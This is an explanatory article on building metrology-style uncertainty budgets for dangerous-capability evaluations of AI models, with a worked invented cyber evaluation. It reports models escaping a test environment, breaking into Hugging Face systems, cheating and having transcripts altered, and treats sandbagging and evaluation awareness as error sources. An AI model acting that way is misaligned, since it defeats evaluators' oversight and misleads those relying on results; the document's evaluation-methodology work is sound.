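# Total bias and uncertainty budgets for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

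## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and what an uncertainty budget is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause, or help someone cause, a specified serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. The evaluator gives the model tasks that stand in for steps of the harm, scores its attempts and compares the score with a threshold, the level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator requires action. Anyone acting on the result needs to know how far the score could be from the true value. An uncertainty budget, a tool from metrology (the science of measurement), is a table of all the known sources of error in a measurement, with the size and direction of each, the evidence for it, and a combined total.

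Developers run these evaluations on their own models, often before release, and so do government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno contrasts them with alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. Dangerous-capability evaluations examine what a particular actor could accomplish with the model, which differs between a novice and a state laboratory that already has the staff and materials.

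Evaluation results can determine whether a developer must add safeguards, restrict access or hold a model back, because developers and regulators often define their thresholds for these measures in terms of evaluation scores. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that existing regulations and company commitments require risk assessment, citing the EU, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

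The consequences of an error in the score therefore depend on its direction. If the evaluation underestimates the model, the developer may release it without the safeguards that its real capability calls for, and outsiders bear the harm. If the evaluation overestimates the model, the developer delays or restricts it unnecessarily. That is a loss because the same skills are useful to defenders. CSIS reports that the systems in a US government cyber competition found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches. Song and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", taken from the International AI Safety Report, in which early mitigations can turn out unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. Their dilemma is about when to act, but measurement errors seem to have similar effects. A later test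 can correct an overestimate after some delay, but an underestimate may be discovered only after release, as when users could get bomb-making instructions out of one recent system by asking in Morse code.

A single plus-or-minus figure hides this asymmetry. An evaluator needs to know which way each error pushes as well as how large it is.

### Error, bias and uncertainty

Physical laboratories once disagreed on how to state the quality of a measurement. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, asked for a common method. Of the 32 national laboratories that received a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all of them wanted a single procedure, but they disagreed on which one. The method eventually agreed is set out in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of a 1995 text. It was published by the Joint Committee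 for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in which eight international organisations take part. Metrologists call it the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*.

The first step in a measurement is to define the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured, and state the conditions under which it is defined. The required accuracy determines how detailed the definition must be. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. A laboratory has to specify the temperature and pressure if it states the bar's length to the nearest micrometre, because both affect it, but not if it states the length to the nearest millimetre. A definition that is too loose for the accuracy claimed adds uncertainty to the result.

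Two results that CSIS cites show how much the findings of an AI evaluation depend on what it measures. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. The results do not contradict each other, because the first study measured protocol writing and the second measured laboratory work, neither of which is the same as "biological capability".

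Error is the result of a measurement minus the true value. It has two parts. Write x for the result, τ for the true value, and m for the average that an evaluator would get from an infinite number of repetitions under the same conditions. Then

x − τ = (x − m) + (m − τ).

The first bracket is random error, which causes the variation seen across repeated results and averages out to zero. The second bracket is systematic error, or bias, which shifts every repetition in the same direction. Averaging four times as many independent repetitions halves the typical size of the random error but does not change the bias.

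Nobody knows τ, so a laboratory cannot report the error itself. It can report uncertainty, which JCGM defines as a parameter describing "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Expressing every source of doubt this way lets an evaluator compare and combine sources of very different kinds. A result can have a large uncertainty but a small error if it happens to lie very close to the true value.

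### Type A and Type B evidence

JCGM recognises two ways of arriving at a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. With n independent readings q₁ to qₙ and their mean q̄, the evaluator computes

s² = Σ(qₖ − q̄)² / (n − 1)

and takes s/√n as the standard uncertainty of the mean. In one illustration, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C. Repeated runs of a model on the same task supply evidence of this type.

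A Type B evaluation uses anything else the evaluator knows, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate, a handbook or general experience with the equipment. The evaluator converts that knowledge into a standard deviation. If a certificate gives the uncertainty of a one-kilogram weight as 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. Often the evaluator knows only that a quantity lies within ±a of some value. If there is no reason to favour any part of that range, the evaluator treats all values in it as equally likely. The variance of this uniform distribution is (2a)²/12 = a²/3, so the standard uncertainty is a/√3.

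Type A and Type B refer to the kind of evidence used, not the kind of error. An evaluator can use repeated observations to find the uncertainty of a correction for bias, and can use prior knowledge to estimate the size of a random effect. A well-founded Type B judgement can be as good as a short series of measurements, because a standard deviation computed from ten normally distributed readings is itself uncertain by about 24 percent, and one from fifty readings by about 10 percent. But JCGM assumes that Type B evaluations draw on comparatively reliable information. That condition looks harder to meet for AI, because a newly trained model does not come with a calibration certificate, and no handbook gives the amount by which a better prompt would have raised its score.

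The method also requires the evaluator to have already corrected the result for every recognised and significant systematic effect. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that draws a little current and so disturbs the voltage it measures. The technician calculates the disturbance from the electrical resistances involved and adjusts the reading. Those resistances are uncertain, so the correction is too, and its uncertainty gets its own line in the budget. The estimated bias is not in the budget because the technician has already removed it from the result.

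JCGM asks for every effort to identify systematic effects, but acknowledges that an unrecognised effect cannot be included in the uncertainty, even though it contributes to the error. A budget can therefore be correct in every line and still give a total far smaller than the actual error.

### A complete budget for a length

Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, works through a budget for a length of 50.00 mm with three sources of error.

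| Source | Stated value (mm) | Assumed distribution | Divisor | Standard uncertainty (mm) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | ±0.03 | normal | 2 | 0.015 | 68% |
| Resolution | ±0.005 | rectangular | √3 | 0.0029 | 2% |
| Repeatability | none | normal | 1 | 0.010 | 30% |
| Combined | | | | 0.018 | 100% |

Calibration and resolution are Type B lines, and repeatability is a Type A line. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, which holds when the sources are independent. Piano doubles it to get an interval with roughly 95 percent confidence, giving a result of 50.00 ± 0.036 mm.

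The last column is the practical reason for drawing up the table. About two thirds of the variance comes from calibration, so the money should go on a better calibration rather than more readings. Even removing the repeatability line would only reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.018 to 0.015 mm. Evaluators of AI models face the same choice when they decide whether to pay for more runs or for work on another source of uncertainty. The table has no column for direction because known biases have already been corrected and all three entries are symmetrical. An AI evaluation will need that column if it has biases that nobody has been able to correct.

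A more demanding example from JCGM shows how an uncertainty budget can include a quantity that was not measured directly. A laboratory compares a 50 mm steel gauge with a standard gauge of known length. The calibration of the standard contributes 25 nanometres of standard uncertainty, the comparison 9.7, and a possible difference in how the two pieces of steel expand 2.9. The fourth contribution comes from a possible temperature difference between the gauges. They should be equally warm but might differ by up to 0.05 °C either way, an estimate that JCGM treats as reliable only to 50 percent. This rough bound contributes 16.6 nanometres, the second-largest amount in the budget. The four contributions combine to 32 nanometres, or 34 when the calculation includes effects that act jointly.

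The temperature line works because physicists know how much steel lengthens per degree, so a bound on temperature gives a bound on length. For many of the conditions that affect a model's score, nobody has an equivalent of the expansion coefficient.

### Instrument and object in an AI evaluation

Before drawing up a budget for an AI evaluation, evaluators have to identify the instrument and the object it measures. In a hypothetical evaluation of network attack, the tasks are practice networks that the model has to break into. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The grader is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The tasks, scaffold and grader together form the instrument, and the model is the object measured, corresponding to the steel gauge.

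On this view, a metrologist would expect a score to change with the scaffold. JCGM calls anything that affects a result without being the measurand an "influence quantity", such as the temperature of a micrometer. CSIS notes that model performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and user expertise. Each of these is an influence quantity unless the evaluator includes it in the definition of the measurand.

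The boundary between object and instrument is partly a matter of choice. If the measurand is what the model can do with a particular set of tools, that scaffold is part of the object, and only the tasks and grader are the instrument. Song and colleagues face the same difficulty in classifying safety techniques, because the classification depends on whether a filter or scaffold counts as part of the system. The grader may also be a language model, which makes one model part of the instrument that measures another. Some work in metrology uses these terms differently. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, treats a machine-learning model as the measurement model, the calculation that turns sensor data into a value. Its methods address the uncertainty of such a model's output, not the uncertainty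 of a claim about what a model can do.

Unlike a steel gauge, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and it may interfere with the evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

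Both government and researchers have called for metrology in AI evaluation. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid, and that some presentations of benchmark results omit even error bars. They list as an open question how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate the sources of uncertainty in an evaluation. Song and colleagues find that current approaches to AI risk assessment generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and judge that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. They expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins, which would benefit developers as well as regulators. Both documents set research agendas, and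 neither contains a worked budget.

JCGM asks those who report a measurement to list all components of uncertainty and document how they evaluated each one. A limited search found no published dangerous-capability evaluation that does this. The search did not systematically cover developers' system cards or government institutes' reports, so one of those may contain a complete budget.

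## Stating the quantity to be measured and listing the sources of error

Whether a model is dangerous depends on who uses it, for what and with what resources, so an evaluator has to specify these before measuring. Unlike the length of the steel bar in JCGM's example, the quantity measured in a dangerous-capability evaluation needs several stated conditions even for a rough result.

"Network attack", for example, includes finding a weakness, exploiting it and moving through the network, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators. It tells them to give an operational definition of what they measure, say what it excludes and keep its components separate.

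The definition must also include the number of attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in 38% of independent attempts at a task has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.62⁵). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of one success, because a low success rate may still matter if an attacker can afford many tries.

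The choice of actor determines how much effort the evaluator has to match. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) separate misuse by people from harm that a model causes on its own. For misuse, the reference point is the most that malicious users could get out of the model. Evaluators can test with advantages those users would lack, such as a version without safety training and the means to fine-tune it (train it further). A model acting alone offers no such reference point, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming that an evaluation has done this.

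The definition of the quantity to be measured should include the computing budget, tools and further training, because performance changes with them. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in budget, to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes the model under that scaffold and budget and is not an upper limit on its performance.

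The definition of the quantity to be measured has to give the model's version, its host and the safeguards in force, because the model's name does not fully identify it. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can take in or store its weights at lower precision, and the International Network warns that the resulting versions can differ materially in capability.

Bias has no meaning until the measurand is defined, because there is no true value from which the results could deviate. If an evaluator gives a model an expert's scaffold but leaves its refusal training in place, the score is probably too high as a measure of what a novice could do with the released product. It is probably too low as a measure of what a state laboratory could do with a stolen copy, because the laboratory would train the refusals away. Developers and critics who argue over whether an evaluation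 brought out a model's full ability may therefore agree on all the evidence but have different measurands in mind.

### Theories of capability

A full list of conditions still leaves open what the number stands for. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score rests on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one, and that evaluators should state it. Most evaluators average success over tasks. In doing so they adopt classical test theory, a model of human examinations from the early twentieth century, in which the observed score φ is

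φ = θ + ε,

where θ is the true score and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. Every task counts equally.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, treats ability as a hidden quantity. The probability of success on task i is

σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ),

where θ is now the ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the task, aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two models with the same average can have different abilities if they fail on different tasks. Jo and Wilson tried both theories on seven open-source models. One model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on the easier set. The two theories generally ranked the models in the same order. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone comparing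 one model with a fixed threshold, which only has a meaning on a particular scale.

Other theories break capability into skills. A cognitive diagnostic model lists the skills that each task needs and allows for slips and lucky guesses, and a Bayesian network also lets some skills depend on others. Jo and Wilson applied both to the same results. The network gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning because it could attribute some failures to missing world knowledge. A fifth theory uses response time, but for most current models response time mainly reflects hardware and network delays.

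All five theories treat errors as noise. Jo and Wilson think that this fails for AI models, whose results shift systematically with wording, settings and context. They amend classical test theory to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ,

where s, r and g are the shifts caused by the wording xᵢ of task i, the settings h and the context c. These shifts are contributions to the bias, m − τ, and an inventory of error sources is an attempt to fill in the dots. The equation also shows a limit of repetition. If each task has only one wording, no number of runs can separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ).

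Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which a quick average is good enough. This objection is weak when a score determines whether a company may release a model. The second is that a score should predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret it as a skill. This seems stronger because a regulator would welcome a number that reliably predicted attacks, but there have probably been too few serious attacks by AI models to test such predictions. Jo and Wilson do not claim that any one theory is correct. They offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

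Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, go further and reject the average as a measure of capability. They regard a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and a laboratory measures fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. The corresponding quantity for a model is the function

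p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v given measurable features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability changes. For cyber attacks, Voudouris and colleagues suggest that π might include the complexity of the chain of exploits, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialised knowledge required. The result is a curve, from which an evaluator can read off the level of difficulty at which success falls below some critical value.

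One can distinguish capability, which varies with the demands of a task, from propensity, which varies with incentives. Refusals and sandbagging seem to belong with propensity, since they affect what a model attempts, not what it can do. An evaluator who wants to measure capability therefore has to treat refusals and sandbagging as sources of error.

Voudouris and colleagues also reject item response theory as usually practised, because it infers a task's difficulty from the same pattern of successes that it is meant to explain. They want evaluators to measure difficulty independently, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of a cyber task make it hard for a language model. They compare the situation to early thermometry, before physicists had established which quantities reliably tracked heat. For now, the disposition view specifies the kind of quantity to look for but not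 its units. A workable compromise might be to report the average together with a breakdown by whatever demands the evaluator can measure.

### An invented evaluation

A hypothetical evaluation shows how these choices affect a result. A developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches a 50% success rate on network intrusion. An evaluator runs a new model five times on each of 100 cyber tasks, and 190 of the 500 runs (38%) succeed. The developer claims the model is below the threshold.

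In the invented example, the measurand is the average probability that one named version of the model succeeds in a single attempt at an intrusion task, over the class of tasks from which the 100 test tasks came. The actor is a skilled criminal group that has trained away the model's refusals, has three months to build a scaffold and can spend 100 million tokens on each attempt. The evaluator used one scaffold and a limit of 10 million tokens, and the tested version still refused some requests. These differences are possible sources of bias, though they would not be if the measurand were performance under the test conditions.

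The definition must also specify the mix of tasks. Suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks involve a single weakness and the other 50 need a chain of exploits, and that the model succeeded in 175 of 250 runs on the single-weakness tasks (70%) and 15 of 250 on the chains (6%). The average is 38%. With 75 single-weakness tasks and 25 chains, the same model would average 54% and exceed the threshold. A criminal group free to choose its targets might care only about the 70%, which is why Voudouris and colleagues' argument against averages matters in practice. But the invented developer's threshold is an average, so the measurand must also be an average, with the mix of tasks stated.

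### The inventory of error sources

The inventory below lists the sources of error in the invented evaluation but not their sizes. "Direction" is each source's effect on the score relative to the invented measurand. A and B are JCGM's labels for two types of evidence: A is evidence from repeated observations, and B is all other evidence.

| Source | Likely direction | Observable indicator | Type of evidence |
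|---|---|---|---|
| Task sampling | Either way | Spread of success rates across tasks | A |
| Run variation | Either way | Disagreement between runs of one task | A |
| Grader error | Either way | Disagreement with human graders on a sample | A |
| Faulty tasks | Mostly too low | Missing files or wrong answers found on inspection | A |
| Computing budget | Too low | Success still rising at the token limit | A up to the largest budget tried, then B |
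| Scaffold | Too low, unless tuned on the test tasks | Gains from other scaffolds | A for scaffolds tried, B for the rest |
| Refusals | Too low | Refusals in transcripts | A |
| Contamination | Too high | Lower success on altered or new tasks | A if such tasks exist, otherwise B |
| Cheating | Too high | Shortcuts in transcripts and network logs | A |
| Sandbagging | Too low | None that is reliable | B |
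| Gap between test tasks and real harm | Either way | None before a real attack | B |

The scaffold row has two directions because an evaluator who adjusts prompts and tools on the tasks that produce the final score will fit the scaffold to those tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result, with no overlap. In the invented evaluation, all 100 tasks count towards the result, so the evaluator must have tuned the scaffold on other tasks.

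Contamination and cheating need a clear boundary because both can give a model answers it did not work out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes four routes through training data and a fifth in which the model finds the answer during the test. Keeping the tasks private closes only one of the five. A private cyber task may, for example, be based on a published vulnerability report that the model may have read. The inventory classes the four training routes as contamination. It classes answers found during a run as cheating, along with tricks that make the grader accept a wrong answer.

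The evidence for cheating is mostly in transcripts, and NIST describes a tool that CAISI built to search its past evaluations for cheating. Transcripts can be altered, however. Angulo and colleagues, citing the independent investigation, note that this happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They therefore recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

The gap between test tasks and real harm is the hardest source of error to address. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a test task is evidence of safety only if success on it is necessary for the harm. Otherwise, a model could fail the test and still cause the harm by another route. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a practice network may lack the defenders who would stop a real intrusion. Where testing the harm itself is unacceptable, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how success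 varies with difficulty on harmless tasks of similar structure and extrapolating to the harmful ones. This requires measures of difficulty that apply to both kinds of task, which are hard to find.

The claim is that the model's success rate is below 50%, so only errors that make the score too low could make the claim false. Correcting for contamination or cheating would move the score further below the threshold. The claim is false if the other errors together lower the score by at least 12 percentage points.

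The same failure can be evidence for several rows of the budget. If the model failed a task in all five runs, the task may be beyond its ability, may be faulty, or may need more tokens than the model was allowed. The model may also have refused the task or deliberately underperformed. Transcripts will show the cause in some cases. The evaluator should assign each failure to only one row, or it will be counted more than once in the total.

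### What existing guidance asks evaluators to disclose

Five documents cover parts of this inventory. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The standard covers how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The International Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI wrote and that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*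 reported in October 2026. The fifth document is a playbook from OpenAI, a developer whose own models outsiders evaluate.

| Guidance | Main scope | Rows left out |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Thiergart | Evaluations used to argue that a model is safe | Task sampling, run variation, grader error, faulty tasks, contamination, cheating |
| McCaslin and colleagues (summary checklist) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Contamination, cheating, sandbagging |
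| International Network | Automated tests, mostly without tools | Scaffold; sandbagging except through evaluation awareness |
| NIST (draft AI 800-2) | Automated benchmarks | Probably sandbagging |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluations of capabilities and safeguards | Task sampling, run variation; grader error except as a faulty task |

Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with evaluators who wrongly conclude that a model is safe, so it makes sense that their list leaves out contamination and cheating, which raise scores. But the list, which they describe as non-exhaustive, also leaves out faulty tasks and harsh graders, which can hide a capability. It does not name the computing budget either, although their assumption of adequate elicitation covers it.

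The International Network largely leaves agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools over many steps, to other documents. The invented evaluation is agentic. The Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among others, for scaffolding and the isolation of the test environment, but not for evaluation awareness, so sandbagging is the most likely gap in the NIST draft.

OpenAI gives the fullest treatment of computing budget and scaffold. Its closing list of disclosures includes attempts, tokens, time and cost, and the checks for cheating, refusals, contamination and sandbagging. The list has no item for error bars, so a report on the invented evaluation could satisfy all of it and still give the result as 38% with no statement of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues ask for measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, the agreement between graders and the results under other test conditions.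 They also ask developers to state what results would show their conclusion to be false.

The advice on sandbagging is less detailed. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they looked for it. The International Network asks them to report any instance of a model saying that it is being tested, and adds that a model may be aware of the evaluation without saying so.

Leaving aside the NIST draft, whose announcement describes stages of work rather than individual errors, none of these documents requires stating the direction and size of the error from every source, or a combined total. OpenAI comes closest by asking how confirmed cases of cheating and similar problems affected the score.

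Practice seems to fall short of even these requirements. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers, and found that 13% reported an elicitation budget. The figure is rough because the coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry. An uncertainty budget needs the same option, because leaving a row blank has the same effect as entering zero.

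## Estimating random variation from tasks, runs, prompts and graders

In the invented evaluation, 190 of 500 runs succeeded, a rate of 38%. If the runs were independent, the standard uncertainty of that rate would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs, or 2.2 percentage points. A fuller calculation gives about twice as much, because five runs on one task are not independent observations of the model's skill at network intrusion.

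If the model always succeeded or always failed at any given task, repeat runs would add no information, and the evaluator would have 100 observations rather than 500. Real results can come close to this. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models ten times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, a model passed every time or failed every time.

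Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied clustered standard errors, the usual remedy in the social sciences, to language models. They add a term to the ordinary variance for the correlation between results in the same group. For Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H. A software library, *evalci* (2026), implements the method. In the invented evaluation, the groups are the tasks, each with five runs. If ten of the tasks shared a practice network, the evaluator would have to group them by network instead.

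### The variance of a mean score

To see where the uncertainty comes from, write the score of a single run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, as

y = μ + t + p + s + g + e.

Here μ is the success rate the evaluator wants to know, and t is how much easier or harder this task is than average. The shifts due to the prompt, scaffold and grader are p, s and g, and e is the variation from run to run. This equation resembles Jo and Wilson's amended equation, except that the task, prompt, scaffold and grader are now each drawn at random from a population. Their shifts have variances σ_T², σ_P², σ_S² and σ_G², and e has variance σ_R².

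The evaluator uses n_T tasks with n_R runs each, and spreads n_P prompts, n_S scaffolds and n_G graders evenly over the runs. The mean score is then μ plus the average of each kind of shift. Averaging k independent draws divides their variance by k. There are n_T independent task shifts but n_T × n_R independent run errors, and since the different kinds of shift are independent of one another, their variances add:

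u² = σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/(n_T n_R) + σ_P²/n_P + σ_S²/n_S + σ_G²/n_G.

More runs per task reduce only the run term. More tasks reduce the task and run terms but not the last three, so an evaluator with unlimited tasks and one scaffold would still have all of σ_S². A fuller formula also has interaction terms, for example for a scaffold that suits some tasks better than others. That interaction term shrinks with more tasks.

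*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated terms of this kind for 22 benchmarks in which models use tools. It measured how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the small number of scaffolds was the main limit on reliability, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. Because the measure concerns rankings, a scaffold that helps every model equally adds no error. The same scaffold does add error when an evaluator compares one model with a fixed threshold, so scaffolds then leave more uncertainty that extra tasks cannot remove.

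### The figure for the invented evaluation

Suppose the success rates of the invented tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points. Scores of 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38 have a total variance of 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.2356. The law of total variance, which Miller uses for the same purpose, splits this total into the between-task variance and the average run variance. Subtracting the between-task variance of 0.35² leaves an average run variance of 0.1131, which is a standard deviation of about 34 points.

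The evaluator's scaffold came in two versions with different prompts and tools, and each handled 250 of the runs. For this calculation they count as two scaffolds from a population with a standard deviation of 3 points. Prompts need no separate term because each version has its own. A single program graded every run, so there is no spread between graders to estimate, and the evaluator must check and correct the program's errors separately. In squared percentage points,

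u² = 1225/100 + 1131/500 + 9/2 = 12.3 + 2.3 + 4.5 = 19.0,

and the standard uncertainty is 4.4 points. The threshold of 50% lies 12 points above the score. That is 2.7 standard uncertainties, whereas the naive formula would have made it 5.5, and neither figure allows for bias.

Other designs show what further spending would buy.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Scaffolds | Task term | Run term | Scaffold term | Standard uncertainty (points) |
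|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Ten times as many runs on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty by 0.3 points. Spreading the original 500 runs over 500 tasks would reduce it by 1.4 points, but someone would have to build 400 more practice networks. The naive estimate of 2.2 points would be correct for 500 tasks with one run each if scaffolds made no difference.

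The standard deviation of 35 points includes the gap between the model's 70% success rate on single-weakness tasks and its 6% on chains. That gap alone would give a standard deviation of 32 points, while the standard deviation within each group is about 14. An evaluator who fixed an even mix in advance and drew 50 tasks of each kind could leave the gap out of the task term, which would reduce the standard uncertainty to 3.0 points. The evaluator in this invented example drew all 100 tasks together and can estimate the wider class's mix only from that draw, so the standard uncertainty stays at 4.4 points.

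### How realistic the inputs are

The run term in the invented evaluation, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points, has good support. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times on 500 software tasks, with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). The overall score had a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 2 points across identical repetitions, and the best and worst of ten repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

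Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation, because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small differences. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success probabilities across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer. This eliminates the run variance but triples the between-task variance, which extra runs cannot reduce.

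The scaffold term is much less reliable. Two scaffolds are far too few to estimate a standard deviation, so the 3 points have to come from earlier data, as a Type B judgement. One possible source is Messing's (2026) reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. From 22,198 runs of 17 models under six scaffolds, Messing estimated that the advantage a scaffold gives one model over another has a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

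Other results suggest that the standard deviation between scaffolds could be far higher than 3 points. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports differences of up to 27 points between scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. With so few tasks, one configuration's score changed by 13 points when it was rerun unchanged, so some of the difference between scaffolds may be run variation. But the same scaffold came last for all three models, which is harder to explain by chance. If the standard deviation between scaffolds were 10 points, the invented result would have a standard uncertainty of 8.0 points.

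The scaffold term also covers only the variation among scaffolds similar to the two in use. A criminal group with three months to spare would use the best scaffold it could build, so the difference between the evaluator's average score and the score with that scaffold is a bias that this term does not include.

### Graders and total evaluation error

Many evaluations have no program that can decide whether an answer is right. A biology evaluation may ask a language model to judge whether a written protocol would work, and then the choice of grader can matter more than anything else. Messing's framework for such cases, total evaluation error, takes its name from total survey error, which treats every stage of an opinion survey as a source of error. Its mixed model (a regression with both fixed and random effects) describes each score as

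Y = μ + α + φ + τ + λ + interactions + ε + ρ,

where α is the effect of the item, φ of the prompt wording, τ of the temperature and λ of the grader. The interactions cover pairs, such as a grader who is strict about some items only. Whatever the pairs do not explain goes into ε, and ρ is the difference between identical repetitions. Items and prompts are random draws, since the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. Temperature and grader are fixed effects, because evaluators choose them deliberately. Once a pilot study has supplied the variances, the evaluator can divide each by the number of items, prompts, graders or repetitions in a proposed design and so predict its uncertainty before paying for it.

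Messing applied the model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, which also funded the work. Four models answered 36 prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, and three language models graded each of the remaining 141 answers as safe or unsafe. About 94% of the answers were plainly safe, and the graders disagreed mainly about the rest.

Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, graders' disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and their different reactions to prompt wording for 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and prompt wording alone less than 0.5%. The three grader terms together made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when any one grader was left out, so no single grader was responsible. Across this study and a second one on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53–70%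 smaller than the corrected ones. The naive standard error for the invented evaluation is 50% too small, but there the shortfall comes from tasks and scaffolds.

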